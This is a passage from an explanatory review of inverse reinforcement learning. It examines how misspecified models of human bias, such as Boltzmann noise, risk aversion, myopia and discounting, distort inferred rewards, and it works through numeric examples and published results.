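A commuter can choose between a road that always takes 30 minutes and one that takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise. The second road averages 24 minutes, but the commuter is risk-averse and chooses the first on 80% of mornings.

A Boltzmann learner is given these times and sets β to 0.5 per minute. If only time mattered, the sure road would be 6 minutes worse, and the model would predict that the commuter takes it on 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × 6)), or 5%, of trips. The commuter's actual share of 80% requires β × gap to equal ln 4, or 1.39, so the sure road must be 1.39 / 0.5 = 2.8 minutes better overall. Since it is 6 minutes worse on time, the learner infers that the commuter values something else about it, perhaps the scenery, at 8.8 minutes.

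The false bonus does no harm at first. An assistant that acts on it picks the sure road, as the commuter usually does. Then the city repairs the other road, which now takes 24 minutes every day. Its average is the same as before, so the assistant, which still rates the sure road as if it took 21.2 minutes, keeps picking the sure road. The commuter, who never cared about the scenery, now loses 6 minutes every morning.

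The commuter specifically dislikes the 60-minute trip, perhaps because it means missing a meeting. If that trip feels as bad as 148 ordinary minutes, the risky road feels like an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 148 = 32.8 minutes, and a β of 0.5 again predicts the sure road on 80% of mornings. A learner with this model would expect the commuter to take the repaired road on 95% of mornings, while the Boltzmann learner expects 20%.

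Changing β doesn't prevent the mistake. The inferred bonus is 6 + 1.39/β minutes, which is more than 6 for every positive β, so the learner always prefers the 30-minute road to one that is certain to take 24. The mistake is the same whether the commuter's caution is a reasonable taste or an error of judgement, because the learner's model can't represent either.

Limited attention can produce a similar false preference in the inferred reward. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests standard IRL on simulated drivers who overlook some obstacles. Because the learner assumes that drivers notice everything, it can explain driving over ice by inferring a bonus for doing so.

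### When inference is worse than none

Researchers cannot easily check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward, because they would have to infer that too. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated biased people whose rewards they had chosen. They generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Each action led at random to one of two next states. Three states carried a reward, each with four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate rewards. A simulated person with one bias, such as myopia or optimism, acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. A Bayesian learner then computed the probability of each candidate exactly, so any failure came from the behavioural model rather than a poor search.

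The score was the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true reward. A learner with no data, which assigns equal probability to all 64 candidates, has a log loss of ln 64, or 4.16. A learner that is confident in a wrong answer and assigns the true reward a probability of only 0.001 has a log loss of 6.9.

A learner that assumed Boltzmann noise with a β of 10 could do worse than one that made no inference at all. This wrong assumption also did far more damage than the biases themselves, since a learner that knew the bias performed only somewhat differently from one bias to another.

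A small grid with two rewards and a hole in the ice shows how this happens. A myopic person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the distant reward and walks to the nearby one. The Boltzmann learner assumes the person considered both, so it concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. If the distant reward is four times as large, each additional walk to the nearby reward makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

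The learner did not need to know the bias exactly. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann noise. Assuming the wrong kind of myopia also helped. When simulated people planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, a learner that assumed they discounted the future too steeply still did better than the Boltzmann learner. The same was true when the two kinds of myopia were swapped.

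These results assume a person with a single bias, which the researchers wrote as a formula. Real people have several biases at once, and nobody has a complete list. The experiments show how much a learner can lose by ignoring a strong bias, but not how much it typically loses with real people.

### Biased behaviour can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that, for every bias except loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias made inference better than it was with a perfectly rational person, if the learner knew the bias. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps of behaviour, a certain degree of optimism gave the best results.

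A rational person often makes the same choices under different rewards. Suppose one option is worth θ and the other nothing, where θ is 1, 2 or 3. A rational person always takes the first option, so an observer can't learn which value θ has from their choices. A Boltzmann chooser with a β of 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on θ, so the observer can infer θ from a long record of choices. Chan and colleagues use this example to prove that Boltzmann choices can be more informative than rational ones by an arbitrarily large margin.

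The same effect appeared in a driving simulator. The simulated driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight, so the learner still assigned the true weight a typical probability of 25%, the same as before watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead and put a high weight on speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, and the learner then assigned the true weight a probability of about 50%.

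Abdel Sadek and colleagues reach a related conclusion about people who are still learning a task. If we know only that someone's choices approach the best ones over time, we can't tell how they rank the worse options. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule, we can infer this ranking from their mistakes, and the researchers can bound the error in the inferred reward based on how often the person visits each state. They also point out that the rule is an odd model of limited people, because a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly to make mistakes in exactly the right proportions.

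The extra information helps only a learner that interprets it correctly. When the driver leaves the road, a learner that knows about the driver's short planning horizon can infer that the driver loves speed, while one that assumes good planning might conclude that the driver doesn't mind leaving the road.

### Can a fitted β absorb the bias?

Chan and colleagues gave their Boltzmann learner a fixed β. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the model does better if the learner first estimates β from the person's behaviour in a calibration phase, where the person acts on a reward the learner already knows. In their simulations, each person gave five demonstrations for each of four known rewards, and then five for an unknown one. They measured regret, the amount of true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward.

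Suppose the experimenters ask the risk-averse commuter to care only about time and offer the same two roads. If the commuter still takes the sure road on 80% of mornings, the best-fitting β is zero. The learner then treats such choices as uninformative, infers no bonus, and keeps its prior. If, under that prior, people like to save time, it picks the repaired road. But if the calibration includes only roads whose travel times are certain, the fitted β is 0.5 and the learner again infers the false bonus.

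In the simulations, fitting β instead of fixing it at 1 reduced regret for myopic people and for people who judged an experience by its peak. The simulated people already chose with a β of 1 on their distorted values, so fitting β helped by compensating for part of the bias, not by estimating the noise more accurately. For optimistic people, fitting β did not help, and regret grew with the strength of the bias.

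Two further tests help explain the difference. The fitted β for myopia was about the same whatever the known reward, so a value from the calibration phase still applied later, whereas the fitted β for optimism varied from one reward to another. When optimism or pessimism was extreme, the Boltzmann model did not fit the behaviour well under any reward in a large sample.

A good fit did not guarantee a good inference either. For extremely myopic people, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely and β was stable, yet the learner still did worse than one that knew the bias. Someone who looks barely one step ahead behaves much the same whatever lies further away, so all the sampled rewards fitted about equally well.

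### Why too high a β does the most harm

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks an option whose reward is d below that of the best one. A learner that assumes a given β assigns that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × d) under the true reward. For example, a commuter might once take a road that is 10 minutes slower. If the learner assumes a β of 0.1 per minute, the limit is 0.37, and it treats the choice as an ordinary slip. If it assumes a β of 1, the limit is about 1 in 22,000, so one slip is enough to convince it that the commuter doesn't mind long drives.

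Too low a β has a milder effect. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes, and too low a β only makes the learner less confident than it could be. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when there is no good estimate of β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this advice with a different algorithm. Its experiments paired simulated demonstrators at four levels of rationality with learners that assumed one of the same four levels. With few demonstrations, the learners did best when they assumed the demonstrator was less rational than it really was.

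The advice is mainly about short records and random mistakes. For the risk-averse commuter with a long record, a lower β makes the inferred reward worse. At a β of 0.1, the false bonus grows from 8.8 to 19.9 minutes, because it takes a larger gap in value to explain the same 80% choice rate. The learner would then send the commuter down the 30-minute road even if the other road always took 11 minutes.

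The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a learner should ask for. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but comparisons between two behaviours were better when β was low. A noisy person who can demonstrate anything will often do something uninformative, whereas a learner can choose a comparison in which either answer is useful. A learner with the wrong β may therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback as well as misinterpret what it receives.

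Ghosal and colleagues tried the method on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations deliberately difficult. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was largest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to show how well the method works in general. Fitting β also depends on people acting on a reward that someone else has given them, which Ghosal and colleagues call having to "incept" a reward into a person's head. They leave open how to estimate β when that is impossible.

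### Can a small error in the model ruin the reward?

No behavioural model will ever match people exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

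KL = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / m(a)),

where p(a) is the person's actual probability of action a and m(a) is the model's. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. They describe the reward by a list of numbers, its parameters, and measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and the inferred parameters.

When actions lie on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, even a nearly perfect model of a person's behaviour can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. For any model and any record of behaviour, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

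The proof constructs such a person to fit the record. Suppose someone sets a dimmer switch anywhere from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and the record contains a single setting of 1. The learner reasonably infers that this person likes bright light. But the person could instead like the dark and be a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a setting within a trillionth of full brightness. This range is so narrow that they still have less than a one in a thousand chance of picking a setting in it. Their behaviour is therefore almost the same as the model's, even though the learner's inference is completely wrong.

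This person is mathematically possible, but Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. The person's behavior has to be peculiar exactly where the observed actions fall. The record also isn't typical of what the person does, though it contains their most probable setting.

### When the error stays in proportion

The encouraging result requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against a reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c. This must hold both for the model and for the person. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

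(2/c) × the average KL divergence,

where the divergence compares the model with the person at the person's true reward, in the states that the person actually visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit.

In the two-road example, the unknown parameter is the bonus for the sure road, which the learner knows is between 0 and 10 minutes. The true bonus is 0, so with a β of 0.5 the Boltzmann model gives the sure road 4.7% of the trips. If a slightly biased commuter takes it on 6% of mornings, the KL divergence is 0.0016 and c is 0.011, so the error is at most 0.54 minutes. The learner infers a bonus of 0.50 minutes, so the real error is close to the limit. For the risk-averse commuter, who takes the sure road on 80% of mornings, the limit is wider than the whole 10-minute range and guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit for small departures from the model, but not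 for strong biases.

Hong and colleagues also apply the result to particular biases, such as false beliefs about what actions lead to. The limit on the KL divergence is then proportional to the error in the beliefs, but the factor can be enormous. It is

2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)²,

which comes to 75,000 for five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor γ of 0.98. Even an error of 0.01 in the beliefs gives a limit of 750, and a divergence that large would allow almost any behaviour. A limit that grows in proportion to the error is useful only if the factor is moderate.

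Strong log-concavity roughly means that an action cannot lose its appeal as a reward grows and later regain it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a walk across a 3-by-3 grid. Going up is the best first step if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up is therefore evidence for both a low reward and a high one, and a small error in the learner's model of the person can make its estimate jump from one to the other.

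### The Lunar Lander test

Hong and colleagues ran several simulations to test whether inference is stable in practice. In three grid worlds, simulated people could walk to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were myopic. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the error in the model.

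The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the player flew. The error in the inferred position again stayed in proportion to the model error, both when simulated players misjudged the power of the engines and when they had not finished learning the game.

Finally, 10 people played the game. They tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the centre. A learner that assumes skilled play could therefore infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled games of all 10 people. They then gave the learner a series of models of the player, ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation, with mixtures of the two in between. The closer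 the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position. A small error in the model never produced a very large error in the reward.

This is encouraging evidence because it comes from real mistakes that nobody had written down as a formula. But the test was easier than most real applications would be. The reward was a single number, and each model was a mixture that included the right answer, so the models approached the human data in a straight line. Adding one bias at a time to a model of people isn't guaranteed to move it in the right direction. The learner also faced an average of 10 people, which may hide the errors of individuals.

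### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

In a 2023 paper, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate ask exactly which kinds of behaviour lead a given model to infer a wrong reward, rather than bounding the error for certain biases. They assume unlimited data, so the learner knows the probability of every action in every state.

If the goal is only to learn which actions are best, the Boltzmann model is quite robust. It gives the right answer whenever the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state and takes every action at least occasionally. Within those limits, the errors can follow any pattern, even one that doesn't fit the exponential formula. The half-asleep commuter, who took the faster train on 170 of 200 mornings, meets these conditions. The commuter who drove on 170 mornings because of a false belief does not, because the action they took most often wasn't the best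 one.

A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no errors. A Boltzmann learner is therefore a clear improvement, and Skalse and Abate have now proved what many researchers had assumed.

A learner often needs to rank all the actions, not just find the best one. Suppose three routes take 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and someone takes them on 80%, 5% and 15% of mornings. The Boltzmann model correctly identifies the 30-minute route as the best, but ranks the 50-minute route second. If the 30-minute route closes, the model recommends the slower of the two that remain. The learner is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, although the learner may have the wrong β. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises this work as showing that an incorrect model almost always leads to an incorrect reward. That is fair for the full ranking but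 too strong for the best action, which an incorrect model can still identify.

Sensible behaviour can also violate the weaker condition. Skalse and Abate mention a traveller who may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes because they might miss a connection. The Boltzmann model does not account for later mistakes like this, so it infers that the traveller likes the direct train for some other reason.

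### Nearly right is not enough for a guarantee

The 2023 results also show that the learner must have exactly the right discount factor and exactly the right probabilities for the outcomes of each action. At the time, Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct values would give a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove that this is not guaranteed.

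The distance between two rewards can be measured by how differently they rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Computing it involves removing the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking, rescaling both rewards to the same size and measuring how far apart they are. A small distance guarantees that acting on one reward loses little under the other, relative to the difference between the best and worst policies.

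Suppose a driver can go straight home or stop at a shop on the way, and going straight home is better for them by 5. Their discount factor is 0.90 per step, but the learner assumes 0.91. A second reward function adds 910 for reaching the shop and subtracts 1,000 for the drive home from there. With the learner's discount factor, the two changes cancel, since 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so the learner can't tell the changed reward from the original by observing any behaviour. With the driver's own discount factor, the changes add 910 − 900 = 10, so stopping at the shop seems better by 5 under the changed reward. If the learner settles on that reward, it gets the driver's preference backwards. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the added amounts are larger.

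A slightly wrong probability causes the same problem. If a road is clear 90% of the time, a reward of −20 for a clear road and −60 for a jam averages −24. So does a reward of +1,000 for a clear road and −9,240 for a jam. Boltzmann choices depend only on the average, so we can't use them to tell the two rewards apart. If the chance of a jam is really 11%, the averages are −24.4 and −126.4.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. With a β of 0.5, someone who prefers the train to the car by a hundredth of a minute takes the train on 50.1% of mornings. A tiny bias can lower this to 49.9%, and the learner infers that the person prefers the car. Ruling out such weak preferences does not restore the guarantee, because a reward can be large in ways that cancel out, as in the shop example, while the part that affects behaviour is still tiny.

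### Why these results do not contradict each other

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to better rewards, while Skalse and Abate call IRL highly sensitive to mild errors. Both can be right because they make different assumptions, as do the two sets of simulations.

| Result | People and rewards | Amount of data | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: ignoring a bias can be worse than no inference | Simulated biases, often strong; 64 rewards | Up to 30 steps | Probability given to the true reward |
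| Ghosal and colleagues: a fitted β absorbs part of some biases | Simulated biases; rewards for the colours of grid cells | Five demonstrations | True reward lost by acting on the inference |
| Hong and colleagues: a tiny model error can ruin the reward | The worst possible person | Any fixed record | Distance between reward parameters |
| Hong and colleagues: the error stays in proportion | People and models that are strongly log-concave | Average over possible records | Distance between reward parameters |
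| Skalse and Abate: no guarantee after small errors | The worst case over almost any reward | Unlimited | Difference in how rewards rank policies |

The proportional limit allows a large error in the inferred reward when the model of the person is badly wrong. Strong myopia or optimism can change behaviour as much as the risk-averse commuter's caution does, so the poor results that Chan and colleagues report are compatible with the limit. In the Lunar Lander test, by contrast, the model is already close to the person.

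**Worst cases and typical cases.** A single counterexample disproves a guarantee, even if it almost never occurs. The person with the peculiar dimmer setting and the reward that adds 910 and takes away 1,000 are both counterexamples of this kind. The experiments, which sampled ordinary biases and simple rewards, found no such large errors near the correct model. Large errors could still occur there, but the theorems do not show that they are common. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest asking how likely a large error is, given what is known about people's rewards.

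The error depends partly on which rewards the learner considers possible. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits the behaviour better than all others, and their experiments had a single unknown number. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to assign any value to any step, so many rewards fit equally well and the learner may settle on a strange one. Restricting the rewards can remove the problem. If no more than 10 can be added to or subtracted from the reward at any step, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor shifts the comparison between home and shop by at most 0.1. If only one step in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. These restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them. For example, a learner that assumes the risk-averse commuter cares only about average time cannot recover the commuter's true reward.

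Whether an error counts as large depends on how it is measured. If a person prefers the train by a hundredth of a minute and we infer that they prefer the car by the same amount, the inference is wrong by 0.02 minutes. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible, because the ranking is reversed. Here the small number is a better guide to how much one morning's mistake matters to this person. In other cases the distance between parameters is misleading, as Skalse and Abate object, because multiplying a reward by a thousand makes the distance huge without changing any preference.

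The harm from a wrong β depends on how much data the learner has. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong β is harmless, whereas Ghosal and colleagues find that it can be very harmful. With unlimited data from a true Boltzmann chooser, a wrong β only rescales the reward, but with five demonstrations it determines how much the learner reads into each mistake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this rescaling with an error that more demonstrations do not remove, which arises when the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal of the task.

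Both groups agree that an inferred reward may work badly in a new environment. Hong and colleagues do not try to bound how badly it performs there, because some environments turn small disagreements between rewards into large losses. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee good behaviour once the effects of actions change, even if the model of the person is exactly right. The bonus of 8.8 minutes for the sure road was harmless while the other road was unpredictable, but it added 6 minutes a day to the commute once the city repaired that road.

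## Can the bias be written into the model or learned from behaviour?

The Boltzmann learner wrongly inferred that the commuter likes scenery because its model could not represent the commuter's caution. One remedy is to include caution in the behavioural model and infer it together with the goals. Another is to give the learner enough data to learn the bias. Both help in experiments, but they rely on information that behaviour alone doesn't contain.

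### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built a Bayesian learner that allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their discounting formula divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + k·d. Under this formula, a person may abandon a plan when a smaller reward comes close. A "naive" planner fails to predict this change, while a "sophisticated" one plans around it.

Suppose a doughnut shop stands 4 steps away, on the direct route to a vegetarian café 6 steps away. Someone with k = 1 values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at the café at 10. At the start, the doughnut counts as 6/5 = 1.2 and the café meal as 10/7 = 1.43, so a naive planner sets off for the café. One step from the shop, the doughnut counts as 6/2 = 3 and the meal as 10/4 = 2.5, so the planner goes into the shop instead. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes would take a 7-step route that avoids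 the shop, because at the start the meal by that route counts as 10/8 = 1.25, which is still more than the doughnut's 1.2.

A Boltzmann learner that uses only data on where the naive planner eats infers a preference for doughnuts. A learner that also models the discounting can infer that the café is worth more than 8.4 to the planner, because they set off for it, and less than 12, because they gave in to the doughnuts.

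The learner that Evans and colleagues built infers the discount rate k together with the person's tastes, beliefs and noise level, which often leaves several explanations open. In one example, someone chose the doughnut shop on two trips and the café on one. The learner gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, while a model that left out changes of mind favoured the doughnut shop. In another example, a long route could mean that the person was avoiding temptation, that they wanted noodles and did not know the noodle shop was closed, or that they chose very noisily.

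In a related experiment, 120 people judged explanations for such routes after seeing earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The explanation they rated highest for the direct route was that the walker gave in to temptation, and for the detour, that the walker was avoiding it. People evidently find these explanations natural, but the walkers were invented, so there was no true preference to compare the judgements with.

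### Caution as a set of probabilities

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, replace the average cost in standard IRL with a coherent risk measure. This is a formula that turns an uncertain cost into one number and obeys four rules:

- If one cost never exceeds another, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a fixed amount to a cost adds the same amount to its risk.
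- Multiplying a cost by a positive number multiplies its risk by that number.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so spreading risks never hurts.

A standard example is conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst share α of cases. The commuter's risky road takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise. With α = 1, the measure is the ordinary average, 24 minutes. With α = 0.25, it covers only the worst quarter of trips, which are the 10% with jams and another 15% on a clear road. These average 36 minutes, so a commuter with α = 0.25 prefers the sure 30 minutes, but would switch if repairs made the risky road always take 24. The model therefore explains the choice without assuming that the commuter values scenery.

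Every coherent risk measure also equals the highest average cost over some set of probabilities. With α = 0.25, the set contains every chance of a jam from 0 to 40%, and a 40% chance gives 36 minutes again. The same model therefore fits a commuter who dislikes risk and one who distrusts the odds. Singh and colleagues count this as an advantage, because people often avoid unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, people prefer to draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins the prize. No single belief about the unknown mix explains both choices, but they make sense if people judge each bet by the worst mix they consider possible.

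The learner starts with all possible probabilities and uses each action to rule some out. For example, if the commuter takes the risky road, their set of probabilities cannot include a chance of a jam above 25%, because the road's average travel time would then exceed 30 minutes.

Ten people tested the method in a driving simulator, where they had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With about a minute of training data per person, the learner reproduced driving styles from highly cautious to risk-neutral. It also predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when there was a serious risk of a crash. But a good prediction does not always mean that the learner has identified the person's attitude to risk. Chen and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the game, the inferred set for one participant still covered almost all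 possible probabilities. They propose that a robot choose its own manoeuvres so that the person's next reaction rules out more of the set. In their experiments, this made learning faster.

The third rule makes caution independent of the stakes, which avoids Rabin's absurd conclusion about large bets. With α = 0.8, a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, but accepts once the gain exceeds $167. For a $1,000 loss, the gain must exceed $1,667. But the rule cannot describe households whose caution changes with the size of the risk. Singh and colleagues aim to capture attitudes from risk-neutral to worst-case, which leaves out people who gamble to avoid a sure loss.

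*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) models people's choices using a value function like that of prospect theory. At each step, the simulated person compares the outcome with what they expected and counts the difference as a gain or a loss. The learning algorithm adjusts the function's parameters until the model reproduces the observed behaviour.

### Robots that expect caution

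Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a model of people that combines prospect theory with Boltzmann noise. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 fine, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, driving on was better on average, but most people chose to stop. A Boltzmann model without prospect theory cannot predict that majority. When one option was much better on average, people chose it in 93% of trials, so their caution mattered mainly in close decisions.

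In a second task, a person and a robot arm built a tower of cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Ten people did the task in a laboratory and built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used a Boltzmann model of the person's choices, it predicted the unstable tower and kept reaching for the cup the person wanted. When it used prospect theory, it predicted the stable tower, and the pair finished faster.

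This shows that a robot benefits from correctly predicting what people will choose, but it is weak evidence for prospect theory. A robot that had counted which tower people usually built would have reached for the same cup. In an online version with 50 people, the researchers fitted both models to the share of people who chose each tower, then compared the models' predictions with those same shares. With several free parameters, prospect theory can match almost any split between two options.

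The standard 1992 parameters would have misled the robot. They give a 20% chance a weight of 0.26 and give 105 points 4.3 times the value of 20 points, which makes the unstable tower worth 1.12 times as much as the stable one. One possible reason for the mismatch is that participants learned the odds from videos or practice, and people who learn odds this way tend to give unlikely outcomes less weight.

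The model fitted to the drivers also changed between conditions, from risk-averse when the light rarely turned red to risk-neutral when it usually did. This does not prove that the drivers' attitudes changed, because stopping was the better choice when the light usually turned red, so stopping did not show whether they were cautious.

### A utility curve over the total

Lazzati and Metelli infer a utility curve over the total reward, so their model can represent a person who takes more risks as their winnings grow. They asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a five-step task with monetary rewards. Ten of them gave answers that depended on how much they had already collected. This supports the model, though the group was small and not typical of people in general.

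Knowing every choice a person makes in one task can still leave their utility curve undetermined. Suppose a person takes a sure €50 over an even chance of €150. This choice fits a square-root curve, but it also fits a curve that rises in a straight line to €60 and is nearly flat after that. If the chance of €150 rises to 80%, the square-root curve predicts that the person will gamble, because 0.8 × 12.2 is more than 7.1. The other curve predicts that they will still take the €50, because 0.8 × 60 is only 48. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such disagreements can arise when either the odds or the rewards change. They also prove that knowing a person's optimal behaviour in every possible environment would identify the curve, so watching them in several environments helps.

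All four of the main methods need someone to supply part of the answer:

| Method | What it recovers | What it must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Tastes, beliefs, noise and discounting, as probabilities | The possible biases and their formulas |
| Singh and colleagues | Costs and a set of probabilities | What could happen, how actions affect it, and that the person follows a coherent risk measure |
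| Kwon and colleagues | The parameters of prospect theory, used to predict choices | The person's rewards and the true odds |
| Lazzati and Metelli | Utility curves that fit the behaviour | The person's reward at each step, and that they choose optimally under their curve |

In the last two methods, the learner already knows the reward, which IRL is normally used to find. Lazzati and Metelli describe learning the reward and the curve together as the harder and more interesting problem.

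### Learning how someone plans

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They used a neural network as a "planner", which takes a map and a reward and returns the probability of each action. The version with known rewards works in two steps:

1. The learner observes behaviour in tasks where it knows the reward, and adjusts the network until it reproduces that behaviour.
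2. For a task with an unknown reward, it keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the network's output matches what the person does.

Another version does not require known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used simulated people on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. One planned optimally. Of the other five, one was naive about temptation, one was sophisticated about it, one was short-sighted, and two were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The table averages the published results separately for the six without noise and the six with it, and shows how much of the possible reward one could obtain by acting on the inferred reward.

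| The learner's model of the person | Six people without noise | Six people with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on the person, with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network trained on the person, without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

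For people without noise, learning the bias was no better than assuming optimal behaviour with the same kind of network. The exact planner did better than both, although its assumption was wrong for five of the six people. The networks did worse because they only approximate planning. Even for the person who planned optimally, the learned planner recovered 87% of the possible reward, compared with 98% for the exact planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from inexact planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

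The results for noisy people are more favourable to learning. The network trained with known rewards did better than both fixed assumptions. The exact planner did badly, presumably because it allowed for too few random mistakes. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that assumes the right amount of noise.

The version with known rewards used 7,000 examples of behaviour to learn each planner, far more than one real person could provide. It also assumes the person plans the same way in every task.

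### Going straight from behaviour to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* drops the planner and trains a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards. On the same grids, this recovered nearly all the possible reward for every kind of simulated person. The improvement suggests that much of the earlier loss came from learning a planner and then running it in reverse, rather than from a lack of information in the behaviour.

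In a simulated robotics task, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked the object up. The method inferred a reward from these gestures. A robot trained on this reward moved the object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% when trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress towards the goal.

The method also handled consistent mistakes better than noise. If a demonstrator always reaches toward the mirror image of the goal, a learner that has seen enough examples can reverse the error exactly. This correction is possible because the error has a consistent direction, which is also why such a bias is so harmful to the Boltzmann model.

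With enough data and a flexible enough network, the method's estimate approaches the average of the rewards that fit the behaviour, weighted by how common they are in the training data. Suppose half of the commuters who drive on 170 mornings like driving, while the other half misjudge the travel time. Given only the number of drives, the method will estimate that each of them likes driving half as much as the enthusiasts do, which is the best estimate for the group but wrong for every commuter in it.

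The guarantee also requires new people to behave like those in the training data. In the main robotics experiments, the learner trained on 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled situations for each. When it trained on only 80 tasks, with 100 labelled situations each, average progress in moving an object fell to 2% for one difficult kind of demonstration. Some failures came from situations the labels did not cover, where the inferred reward could favour pointless behaviour.

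### People who are still learning

A person's mistakes may also fade with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone who is still learning which films they like. If the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, a system can do nearly as well by always recommending what they chose last. Its total loss exceeds the person's by at most the loss from one choice.

If someone always picks their favourite, their choices reveal that favourite but not how they rank the rest. A person who always picks thrillers may find everything else dull or like all films equally. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule, their mistakes reveal the ranking too. A system learning from these choices still makes errors, partly because it has seen few choices and partly because the person misjudged some options early on. When the person learns at a typical rate, the system's average error after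 10,000 choices is about a tenth of its error after 100.

That result depends on the person eventually getting the values right, so it does not cover the commuter who keeps believing that the drive takes 25 minutes.

### One behaviour, many goals

Shah and colleagues also tried adjusting the network and rewards together without first training the network on optimal behaviour. Acting on the inferred rewards earned only about 3% of the possible reward. Yet this learner predicted actions on new maps better than the version that started from optimal behaviour. For example, it was right 72% of the time for the unbiased person, compared with 64%. The planner and reward it had learned predicted actions well in combination, but the reward had little to do with what the person wanted.

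In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why data cannot rule out such combinations. They treat a person as a reward R paired with a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

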